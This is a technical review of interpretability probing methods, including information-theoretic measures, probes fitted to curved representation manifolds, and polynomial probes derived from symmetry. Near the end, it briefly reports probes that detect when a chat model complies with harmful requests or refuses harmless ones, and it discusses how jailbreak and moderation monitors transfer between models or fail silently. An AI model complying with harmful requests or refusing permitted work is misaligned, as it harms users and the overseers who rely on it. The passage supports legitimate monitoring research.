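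Voita and Titov also use a "variational code", which encodes the probe's weights directly. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the weights plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags for ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows accuracy and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

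| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones. These vectors identify each word but contain nothing about its context, which matters only for the real tags. The code for the random tags was still much longer because the probe had to learn them word by word. Of ten probe designs tested on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real ones. The variational code also pruned the probe during training. On these vectors, it shrank the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random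 ones.

Code length also separated ELMo from a copy with random weights above the input word vectors. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the accuracies from the two networks' first layers looked similar, at 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the copy, but the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

This approach lets a researcher probe curved representations without first deciding how much flexibility is too much, since a probe that needs many examples to fit a curved boundary takes more bits to encode. But the number of bits still depends on an earlier choice. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that a code for a probe's weights assumes a prior, which is a judgement about which weights are likely. A researcher can make almost any preferred probe look simple by changing the prior. The online code avoids an explicit prior, but Alice and Bob must still agree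 on a type of probe.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore report accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each representation and keep those for which no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. These probes form the Pareto frontier, a curve that shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. To trace it for linear probes, they minimise

−Σ log p(t | h) + λ‖W‖*

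for many values of λ. The first term is the prediction error, ‖W‖* is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix (a measure of its size), and a larger λ favours simpler probes. For MLPs, they measure complexity by how accurately a probe of the same design can memorise shuffled labels. They summarise each frontier by its hypervolume, which is the area under the curve over a fixed range of complexity.

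Their first results show the problem with relying on simplicity alone. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position reserved for a word and zeros elsewhere, so it encodes only the word's identity. Yet for part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by ‖W‖*. The researchers thought the task was too easy, since a lookup table of words and tags was already 86% accurate in English. On the harder task of working out a whole sentence's grammatical structure, the English hypervolumes were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but was slightly behind fastText in Marathi, at 0.25 against 0.27.

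A frontier of accuracy against complexity leaves the reader to decide how to trade one for the other, and its shape depends on how the researcher measures complexity. For example, limiting the rank of a probe's weight matrix restricts which functions the probe can represent, while penalizing the matrix's size only discourages some of them. Pimentel and colleagues call the measurement of complexity "a very open problem".

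### Probes modelled on the network's own parts

A network's architecture offers a less arbitrary limit on the probe. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes that a probe measuring what information a component can access should have exactly the same form as that component. Under this principle, a linear probe is appropriate for a network's final layer, which is a linear function followed by a softmax, but may be too weak for other components.

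The researchers applied the principle to attention heads. A head multiplies one word's representation by a matrix K and another's by a matrix Q, combines the results into a score for the pair, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. They kept this form but trained new matrices so that the weights would indicate which word each word depends on. V is then the set of all predictions that a head of this size could make.

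An average English sentence contained about 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure, according to an estimate from a larger neural network. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, and much less from an untrained network. When K and Q had to be equal, a restriction similar to one in earlier probes, the probe extracted at most 23 bits. The earlier probes therefore probably underestimated how much information an attention head can obtain.

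The researchers also looked at the weights that BERT's own heads compute. No single head's weights strongly resembled a grammatical tree, though several heads may encode one together. The 28.0 bits are thus an upper limit on what one head could use, and BERT may use far less.

The principle also helps answer the objection that a transformer layer can do more than a linear probe. A probe with the same architecture as the layer's MLP would measure what that MLP could extract, including information stored along a curve. However, a researcher must still decide which component to copy. A probe modelled on a single attention head is tightly constrained, but one modelled on all the remaining layers can compute much more and might extract nearly everything that was in the input. The measure would then approach mutual information again and have the same problem.

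### How many examples a probe needs

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously difficult to estimate for representations with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true V-information by at most

4ℜ_N + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N).

B limits the magnitude of the predicted log-probabilities. ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in V can fit random noise on N examples. For many common choices of V, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many examples halve the bound. A richer V has a larger ℜ_N and needs more data. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) shows that several common probing scores have guarantees of this general form. The guarantee for V-information also assumes that the researcher finds the best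 function in V for the sample, which training does reliably for linear probes but not for MLPs.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds how well a probe can do without the network's help. If a network contains no information about N balanced yes-or-no labels, and the probe's weights can store P bits, then the probe's training accuracy can exceed 50% by at most a term proportional to √(P/N), so its accuracy approaches chance as N grows. The derivation treats the labels as N independent coin tosses, so the bound, like a control task, addresses memorisation but not a probe that combines stored features by a simple rule.

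Rege (2024), in *The Probe Paradigm*, is more pessimistic. He sets up a formal framework for shallow classifiers that detect whether a human-interpretable concept is present in a generative model. He proves results about how many examples such probes need and what they cannot do in high-dimensional spaces, and shows that they have significant limitations in the worst case. He concludes that a comprehensive audit of a complex model might be hard even with full access to its internal representations. The worst-case results do not establish that trained networks are usually this difficult to probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies the problem experimentally by training probes as simulated auditors with different amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's layers, on models that include 3,150 small classifiers and four large language models.

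### The choice of family

All of these measures depend on a choice that the theory leaves to the researcher. V-information requires a set of functions, V; description length requires a type of probe or a prior; and the Pareto frontier requires a measure of complexity. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately make no claim about which V is correct. They treat V as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property, which the researcher chooses for reasons outside the theory. Lee and Kondor defend one alternative, deriving the set of functions from symmetry.

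The choice of probe family is especially important for curved representations. V-information for linear probes, like accuracy, cannot distinguish a ring of the twelve months from twelve unrelated clumps. If the months are equally common, V-information is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, in both cases. To learn about the shape, a researcher has to compare several probe families or change the property being predicted. Pimentel and colleagues hoped that comparing probe families would reveal a representation's geometry once the theory was more developed, but they left that to future work.

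Recent research has adopted information measures more readily than it has stated their limits. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that these measures are appealing because accuracy is sensitive to the probe's capacity, the amount of data and the training settings. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses V-information to track contextual information through a language model's layers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites as an advantage that V-information puts many different comparisons on one scale, in bits. But results are comparable on that scale only if they use the same V, since the same activations can contain zero bits for a linear probe and one bit for a quadratic one.

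*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats the performance of a logistic-regression probe as an approximation to mutual information. In the four-point example, that approximation would be zero, although the true value is one bit. It would be safer to describe the score as a measure of the information a linear probe can use.

Xu and colleagues regard the dependence on V as an advantage because it makes the observer's assumptions explicit. This defence is convincing when V describes a specific component that uses the information, such as an attention head of a given size, but it is much weaker when a researcher has picked linear probes only because they are easy to train.

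## The case for probes fitted to curved shapes

With V-information, the researcher chooses the probe family. People who study neural geometry base that choice on the shape a concept takes in activation space. They hold that many concepts lie on curves and surfaces, so a tool that fits one direction per concept can predict well but still misdescribe the representation. Goodfire compares studying a network's computations without knowing these shapes to working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are.

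Goodfire's example of a wrong description comes from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In one language model, Goodfire found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". The dictionary broke this curve into 23 directions, and their automatic labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Legal opinion party labels", don't mention rhyme.

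Shape also matters when researchers change a representation. Goodfire trained a small model on mountain car, a standard simulation of a car in a valley between two hills. The model predicts the next image from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. Its internal vectors for different car positions lay along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers fitted a curve to these vectors and moved the activations along it, the car in the predicted image travelled smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled. Some straight lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there. Position is a single number that a linear probe might still read well, so a direction that works for reading a concept can fail for changing it.

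### Concepts that need more than one direction

Any set of numbers can be written as one list, so a concept that occupies two dimensions might just be two separate concepts side by side. Engels and colleagues propose a definition that rules this out. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

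- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of those cases b is always zero. This would happen if each breed of dog had its own direction, since a dog has only one breed.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because the first coordinate always limits the second. For example, if the cosine of an angle is 1, its sine must be 0. This dependence remains however the axes are rotated, and no straight line covers more than a small part of the circle.

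Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. One score is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. They grouped the dictionary directions of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by a combination of the two scores. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When they combined the scores differently, the ranks were 8th, 105th and 12th, so the result for months depends a good deal on the formula. They say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples. The results are good evidence that irreducible features exist in language models, but they do not show that such features are common.

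### Why a network might bend a line

A circle is a natural way to store months, because they repeat. Years could be stored along a straight line, but *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests why a network might use a curve instead. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. If a quantity z lies on a straight line, a weighted sum can return only z, rescaled or shifted. If the network instead stores z, z² and z³ along three directions, a weighted sum can return any cubic polynomial in z, including one that peaks in the middle of the century. The points then trace a curve through three dimensions. On this account, networks use curves because later layers read them linearly, so advocates of curved and linear probes disagree less than they first appear to.

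Modell and colleagues examined how the seventh layer of GPT-2 represents the years 1900 to 1999. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links, starting from 1900. The resulting order matched the true order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart, and distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances on a scale of log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

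They also looked again at the rings of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. In three dimensions the rings weave up and down, so a probe with one output for the cosine and one for the sine captures only part of their shape.

### Codes that use magnitude

A circle or a curve of years still lies in its own flat subspace, which a linear map can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code for which this fails. They trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state.

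They first assumed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. To test this, they learned a candidate subspace for each position, swapped its contents between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the matching tokens swapped. They tried the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both tests failed on the smallest networks, although these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

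| Size of the state | One subspace per position (%) | One subspace per pair (%) | Magnitude code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In the magnitude code, each token has one direction, and the size of its component in that direction shows the token's position. Suppose the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After the tokens a, b and c, the state is the vector for a, plus a tenth of the vector for b, plus a hundredth of the vector for c. The network outputs the token with the largest component, a, and receives it as the next input. It can then subtract a, which leaves b as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels it layer by layer. It needs 30 directions, whereas a separate direction for every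 token at every position would take 270.

Neither a linear probe nor an MLP could decode the state of the size-64 networks when it had to output the whole sequence at once. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time was about 98% accurate. The MLP's extra flexibility was therefore not enough, and the probe had to follow the right procedure.

Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the claim that networks store concepts only as directions. But in the terms that Garg and colleagues use, the storage is still linear, because the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token at each position. Linear access is missing because the vectors for the same token at different positions point in the same direction. The evidence also comes from small networks on an artificial task. Edits based on the magnitude code worked on the large networks too, even though those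 had a separate subspace for each position, so the success of those edits alone is not enough to determine which code a network uses.

### Probes built for particular shapes

The oldest probe of this kind looks for trees. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether this distance is visible in a network's activations. Their structural probe learns a matrix B so that

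‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' representations. A second matrix does the same for depth, so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches its distance from the top of the tree.

A tree fits because the distances are squared. If three words are attached to a fourth, each is one link from the fourth and two links from the other two, and no arrangement of points has those ordinary distances. But if each link is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, then by Pythagoras's theorem, every squared distance equals the number of links. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the work, joining each transformed word to its closest neighbour gives a good approximation of the tree a human would draw.

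The map B is linear, but the probe's output is quadratic in the activations. This output can be written using only inner products between representations. Replacing these inner products with a kernel, a function that computes an inner product after a non-linear map, gives a version of the probe for trees that lie on a curved surface. White and colleagues proposed such a probe in 2021.

Linear field probes use many simple probes instead of one complex one. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tested them on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When they varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve.

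They then trained a linear classifier with one weight vector for each of nine means, spaced 50 apart. Its accuracy on held-out data ranged from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. Nine unrelated clumps could give the same accuracy, so the evidence for a curve comes from how the weight vectors relate to each other. Vectors for neighbouring means were similar and changed gradually along the scale, an order that a classifier for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not show. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but lost accuracy on distant ones, as expected if each direction is valid only for a short stretch of a curved path.

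In these experiments the curve of activations, which shows where the model stores each mean, is different from the set of weight vectors, which shows the directions that best tell the means apart. Sarfati and colleagues found that straight-line steering had the same drawback as in the mountain-car model. When they pushed the activations straight from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

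These probes require the researcher to decide in advance which values or distances to predict. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data decide. His Manifold Probe searches for a function f of the concept's value z at the same time as the weights w and the constant b of a linear probe, and minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f),

where xᵢ is a representation and J(f) measures how sharply f bends. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which stops the method from choosing f = 0. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Finally, it fits a direction in activation space for each function, and together these trace the curve or surface. For twelve months evenly spaced on a circle, it would find the sine and cosine of the month's angle without being told that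 months repeat.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year, so the standard linear probe had already found the main pattern. Other functions were also predictable, and after a rotation they picked out individual decades. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions responded to single states. Engels and colleagues had used latitude and longitude as an example of a concept that splits neatly into two parts, but this model evidently represents more about location than those two numbers.

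The Manifold Probe is linear in the activations and flexible only in its labels, so it cannot multiply two stored facts together, as the MLP probe probably did on Othello-GPT. This is an advantage over a general non-linear probe, but Modell notes that probing a large model may require tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### Separability without a trained probe

Other researchers measure the shape of two groups of activations without training a probe at all. Manifold capacity, a measure from computational neuroscience, expresses how easily a flat boundary can separate the groups. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compute it as follows:

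1. Label each point xᵢ with yᵢ = +1 or −1 and multiply the point by its label.
2. Form the cone V of all sums of these signed points with weights of zero or more.
3. Draw a random vector t, find the point in the cone closest to it, and record that point's squared length. The average over many draws is N*.
4. The capacity is α = 2/N*.

N* estimates how many dimensions a random projection must keep for the two groups to stay separable. Capacity falls as N* rises, so a higher capacity means easier separation. In the four-point example, if the label is the first coordinate, the cone spanned by the signed points covers a quarter of the plane, N* is 1 and the capacity is 2. If the label is the product of the coordinates, the cone fills the whole plane, N* is 2 and the capacity is 1. Capacity has no training settings to tune. It is also informative when examples are few, because it measures how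 easily points can be separated, even though almost any 256 points can be separated perfectly in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Chun and colleagues measured capacity as a model wrote out its reasoning. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solved 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations, and wrote down the result of every operation in order. For a given operation, the researchers grouped the activations by whether its correct result was true or false. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell to nearly the level for random labels. It rose again, by less, when a later operation used that result. The accuracy of linear probes, by contrast, stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two operations. The same rise and fall in capacity appeared in two other models and in a task where the model checked applicants against eligibility rules.

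Chun and colleagues conclude that probes detect information the model has retained, while capacity detects information that is ready for use. The timing supports this, especially the second rise, which occurred even when they stopped the model from writing the earlier results again. But "ready" may be too strong a word. If a linear probe can still read a result with over 90% accuracy, a neuron with the same weights could read it too, even when low capacity shows that few directions would work.

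### Choosing a shape after seeing the data

A researcher can recognise a familiar shape in a plot and then choose the axes, distances and probe that bring it out. Several of these results involved such choices. Engels and colleagues usually plotted the second and third principal components, the directions with the second- and third-largest variation, because these showed the circles most clearly. Modell and colleagues first compared distances along the curve of years with ordinary differences in years, and they tried the logarithmic scale only after finding a poor match. Their rank correlation doesn't depend on the change of scale, but the correlation of 0.99 for the spacing does, and it would be more convincing if the same scale fitted another model.

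Researchers who look for curves do not always find them. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested several ordered quantities in three models, including the size of a number, measured by how many digits it has. Linear probes predicted number size on new data with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69, but the average activations for the different sizes spread over four or five dimensions in no clear order.

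Bassi and Tomar's finding that the depth of nested brackets forms a one-dimensional manifold is open to doubt. They count it as one because a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variation between the averages for each depth. But in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, while depth 0 stood apart. One outlying point could produce a percentage that high without any curve.

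### Comparing shapes by statistical evidence

The best reply to the charge that shapes are chosen in hindsight is to name the candidates first and choose between them by a fixed rule. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did this for addition and multiplication problems with numbers from 0 to 99, using three language models: GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded activations at the equals sign of problems that the models answered correctly. The concepts they studied included the numbers in the problem, the digits of the answer and the carries.

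For a concept with value v, each candidate shape is a list of functions φ(v). The model of the data is

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise,

where z is the activation within the subspace found by a linear probe, and W stretches and rotates the shape. Kumar and colleagues do not pick the best W. They average the probability of the data over all possible values of W, weighted by a prior, and call the result the shape's evidence. A flexible shape can match many different datasets, so it has to spread its probability more thinly, and it wins only if its extra functions improve the fit enough. They accept a shape if the data are at least about 150 times more probable under it than under a smooth cubic curve with no repeating part.

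The table shows how often each shape had the most evidence across 1,457 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. The parameter ω sets how often the shape repeats.

| Shape | Functions of v | Times it won |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon (a helix whose radius changes) | v, cos ωv, sin ωv, v cos ωv, v sin ωv | 1,208 |
| Torus | two circles with different periods | 230 |
| Cubic baseline | v, v², v³ | 13 |
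| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 4 |
| Open helix | v, cos ωv, sin ωv | 2 |

Neither a line nor a concentric shape ever won. In the 338 cases where the winner beat the runner-up by a wide margin and passed further stability checks, it was always a ribbon or a torus. Earlier research had described these models' representations of numbers as a helix. The ribbon refines that description, since it becomes a helix when the last two functions have no weight. A ribbon also makes sense for ordinary numbers, which grow steadily while their last digit repeats. The torus won more often for quantities that only repeat, such as last digits.

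This only partly answers the charge of hindsight. The ribbon has the most functions of any shape in the table and contains both the circle and the helix. With thousands of examples, even small departures from a perfect helix will outweigh the penalty for flexibility. The ribbon's best score is therefore strong evidence against a helix of constant radius, but weaker evidence that the true shape is a ribbon. The candidates also did not include a set of unrelated points, one for each value, so for a digit with only ten values, the test cannot settle whether the model has a continuous surface or ten separate states. Gupta and colleagues raised the same question about weekdays.

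Kumar and colleagues also asked whether a shape belongs to the probed concept or is inherited from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit might pick up the shape of the product 21 instead. They listed such related concepts in advance, removed them from the activations with a linear projection, and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the concept's own if its advantage over the baseline grew, and as inherited otherwise.

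Of 1,330 shapes, 81% were inherited. The answer's digits and the carries owned none of their 217 shapes, while the numbers in the problem and the intermediate sums and products owned 253 of 1,113. This is partly due to the arithmetic, since a digit fully determined by another quantity has little chance of owning a shape under this rule. The verdicts also depend on which related concepts the researchers listed. Even so, they show that a researcher can find a real curve that fits well and still attach it to the wrong concept.

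## The case for deriving probes from symmetry

Choosing a probe family by its simplicity, by an imagined observer or by the shape of the data leaves much to the researcher's judgement. Lee and Kondor try to derive the family before looking at any data. Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, much as two maps can give the same place different grid references, so they require that a probe family not depend on which coordinates a network uses.

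### Same outputs, different coordinates

The last step of a language model is a readout, which takes weighted sums of the entries in the final representation to produce a score for each possible next token. Suppose network A's final representation has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and its two output scores are also x₁ and x₂. Network B stores u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and its readout returns (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. Both networks produce the same scores for every input, so they behave identically, but their activations differ.

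Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks give identical scores, a single invertible matrix G turns every final representation of the first into that of the second. The theorem assumes that both representations have d entries, that the representations of the inputs span all d dimensions, and that in each network, changing a representation in any direction changes the scores. The proof uses d output scores whose readout weights are linearly independent. These scores give d independent equations, which determine the d activations. Because the two networks' scores are equal, solving the second network's equations gives its activations as a fixed linear function of the first network's.

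If the readout also adds a constant to each score, adjusting those constants can cancel a shift in all the activations, so the general relation is an affine map, h → Gh + b. If two networks' scores only nearly agree, differing by at most ε² in mean square, a linear map still takes the first network's activations to the second's with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second network's readout matrix. This bound is weak when the second network's scores barely change along some direction in its activations.

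A probe on network A should then have a counterpart on network B that gives every input the same score. The linear probe 2x₁ + x₂ on A becomes (3u + v)/2 on B, which is also linear. But a probe that reads only x₁ becomes (u + v)/2, which reads two activations, so it has no counterpart among probes limited to one activation. A researcher restricted to such probes could find a property in A and miss it in B, although both networks contain the same information. To avoid this, Lee and Kondor require that a probe family be closed under affine maps, so that an affine change of coordinates turns any probe in the family into another probe in the family.

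### Why only polynomials remain

This requirement alone rules out very little, since the set of all continuous functions meets it. Lee and Kondor therefore add that the family must be a finite-dimensional linear space. This means that there is a finite list of functions whose weighted sums make up the whole family. With both requirements, they prove the following:

Let V be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions of n activations. If V is closed under all invertible affine maps, then V is either {0} or the space of polynomials of total degree at most ℓ, for some integer ℓ ≥ 0.

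The degree of a term is the number of activations multiplied together in it, so x₁² and x₁x₂ both have degree 2. With ℓ = 0, the family contains only constants, and with ℓ = 1, it contains the linear probes w·h + b. With ℓ = 2, it also includes squares and pairwise products, which are enough to solve the four-point example and to express the structural probe's squared distances.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

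1. Affine maps include shifts, so the family contains f(x + a) whenever it contains f(x). It then also contains the difference between the two divided by a and, in the limit, the derivative of f.
2. A finite-dimensional space that is closed under shifts can contain only polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and products of these.
3. Affine maps also include stretching. If the family contained eˣ, it would have to contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so the family would have infinitely many dimensions. The same argument removes sines and cosines.
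4. Mixing the coordinates of one polynomial of the highest degree produces all the others of that degree, and taking derivatives produces the lower degrees.

The second requirement excludes most other non-linear probes. A typical hidden unit in a neural network computes max(0, x). Shifting this function gives max(0, x − 1), max(0, x − 2) and so on. Each has its kink in a different place, so no finite list of functions can generate them all. A Gaussian kernel, which builds a probe from bumps centred at different points, fails for the same reason.

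### Limiting rank instead of terms

A full quadratic probe on d activations has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. The smallest model that Lee and Kondor tested has 512 activations, so its quadratic probe has 131,841 coefficients. Training that probe took 44 minutes, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe. With 768 activations, training exceeded their computing budget. A quadratic probe on 5,120 activations would have over 13 million coefficients.

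One way to shrink the probe is to keep only a few terms, such as x₁x₂ and x₃². Another is to limit its rank, which is the number of products of weighted sums that it adds together. A rank-1 quadratic probe has the form

f(h) = α(p·h + p₀)(q·h + q₀) + w·h + b,

where p, q and w are lists of weights and the remaining symbols are constants. For 5,120 activations, it has only 15,364 parameters.

Networks A and B show why the two restrictions behave differently. Suppose the property of interest is x₁x₂. In A's coordinates, this is one term and also one product. In B's coordinates,

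x₁x₂ = (u + v)(u − v)/4 = (u² − v²)/4.

It is still one product of two weighted sums, but it now takes two terms, neither of which is the cross-term uv. A probe that kept only the cross-term, because no other term was needed for A, would output zero for all four points of the four-point example, since u or v is zero at each of them. A rank-1 probe only needs new weights, in any number of dimensions, because a weighted sum of activations remains a weighted sum after a change of coordinates.

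A low-rank probe is useful only if the property has a suitable form. In one experiment, Lee and Kondor encoded the width and height of a rectangle in 64 noisy activations and trained probes to predict its area. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.853, and a full quadratic probe reached 1.000. A rank-1 probe reached 0.984 with 196 parameters, about a tenth as many as the full quadratic probe.

### Grammatical agreement

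As a test case, Lee and Kondor used subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. A subject and verb agree in number if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement depends on the product of two features at different tokens.

They first trained 30 linear probes for basic grammatical properties, including part of speech, number and tense. They applied each probe to both the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair, and trained a second probe on these scores to predict agreement. A polynomial in the scores is also a polynomial in the activations, so the theorem still applies. The table shows AUROC on test pairs.

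| Pythia model (parameters) | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank 1 over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

Linear probes do better than chance here, probably because singular words are more common, so a plural word on either side makes a mismatch more likely. The full quadratic family contains every rank-1 probe but scored lower. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its 4,000 training pairs, so it had overfitted.

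The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences. This prevented the probes from recognising the sentence, but it also meant that Pythia had no need to compare the two words. The experiment shows that the model stores number at each token and that a rank-1 probe can combine the two values, but not that the model represents agreement.

The same method may be useful for monitoring. Lee and Kondor trained probes to detect when Alibaba's chat model Qwen-7B either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The probes' target is again a product of two features, the risk of the request and whether the model refused. On held-out responses, a linear combination of the two probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a rank-1 quadratic reached 0.976.

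Probes for single properties rarely needed quadratic terms. On the smallest Pythia model, a full quadratic probe for whether a word is singular or plural had a balanced accuracy of 0.917, compared with 0.919 for a linear probe.

### The part of a representation that probes can see

The same reasoning suggests a way to move probes between models. A set of linear probes gives the same scores to two representations that differ only in directions none of the probes measures. Lee and Kondor treat such representations as a single point and call the smaller space the probe-visible quotient. For example, if a representation has three entries and two probes compute x₁ + x₂ and x₂, then x₃ doesn't affect the scores, and the quotient is the plane of x₁ and x₂.

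They prove that if the probes on two models can produce exactly the same scores for the same inputs, an invertible linear map connects the two quotients, even if one model has more activations than the other. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Its practical value is that only the visible parts have to match. The transfer works as follows:

1. Train a set of linear probes on the source model.
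2. Find the directions that these probes read.
3. Run both models on the same unlabelled texts and fit a linear map from the target model's activations to the source model's visible coordinates.
4. Apply the source probes to the mapped activations.

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-7B and transferred them to several models, including Mistral-7B, from a different developer. They used about 21,000 distinct texts and no labels from the target model. The control was a copy of Qwen-7B with random weights. The table shows AUROC.

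| Property | Qwen-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Sentiment provides the best evidence for shared structure. Its probe performed almost as well after transfer, and much better than a classifier based only on the words in the text, which reached 0.834. For jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training), the same kind of classifier reached 0.981, well above the transferred probe.

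For properties in the original set of probes, mapping the full activations worked as well as mapping the quotient, but the results differed on new properties. A probe for privacy violations, whose direction lay almost entirely outside the visible part, reached 0.929 on Mistral with the full map and 0.677 with the quotient. Lee and Kondor consider this drop an advantage of the quotient, because it shows that the original probes do not cover the property.

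The warning can flag probes that transfer well. For the full map, the researchers report a "silent-failure rate" of 23.8%, or 5 of 21 properties. They count a property as a silent failure only if its transferred probe reached at least 0.75 on all three target models, so these probes worked without a prior guarantee. The warning can also miss poor transfer. Jailbreaking was fully covered but transferred to Mistral at 0.669. When the researchers removed the jailbreaking probe from the set, transfer through the remaining directions rose to 0.922.

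### Objections to the derivation

The theorem about identical outputs applies only to the final layer, but researchers mostly probe earlier ones. Lee and Kondor took the activations for the Mistral transfer from three quarters of the way through each model. Two networks can reach the same output through different intermediate steps, so their middle layers need not be affinely related.

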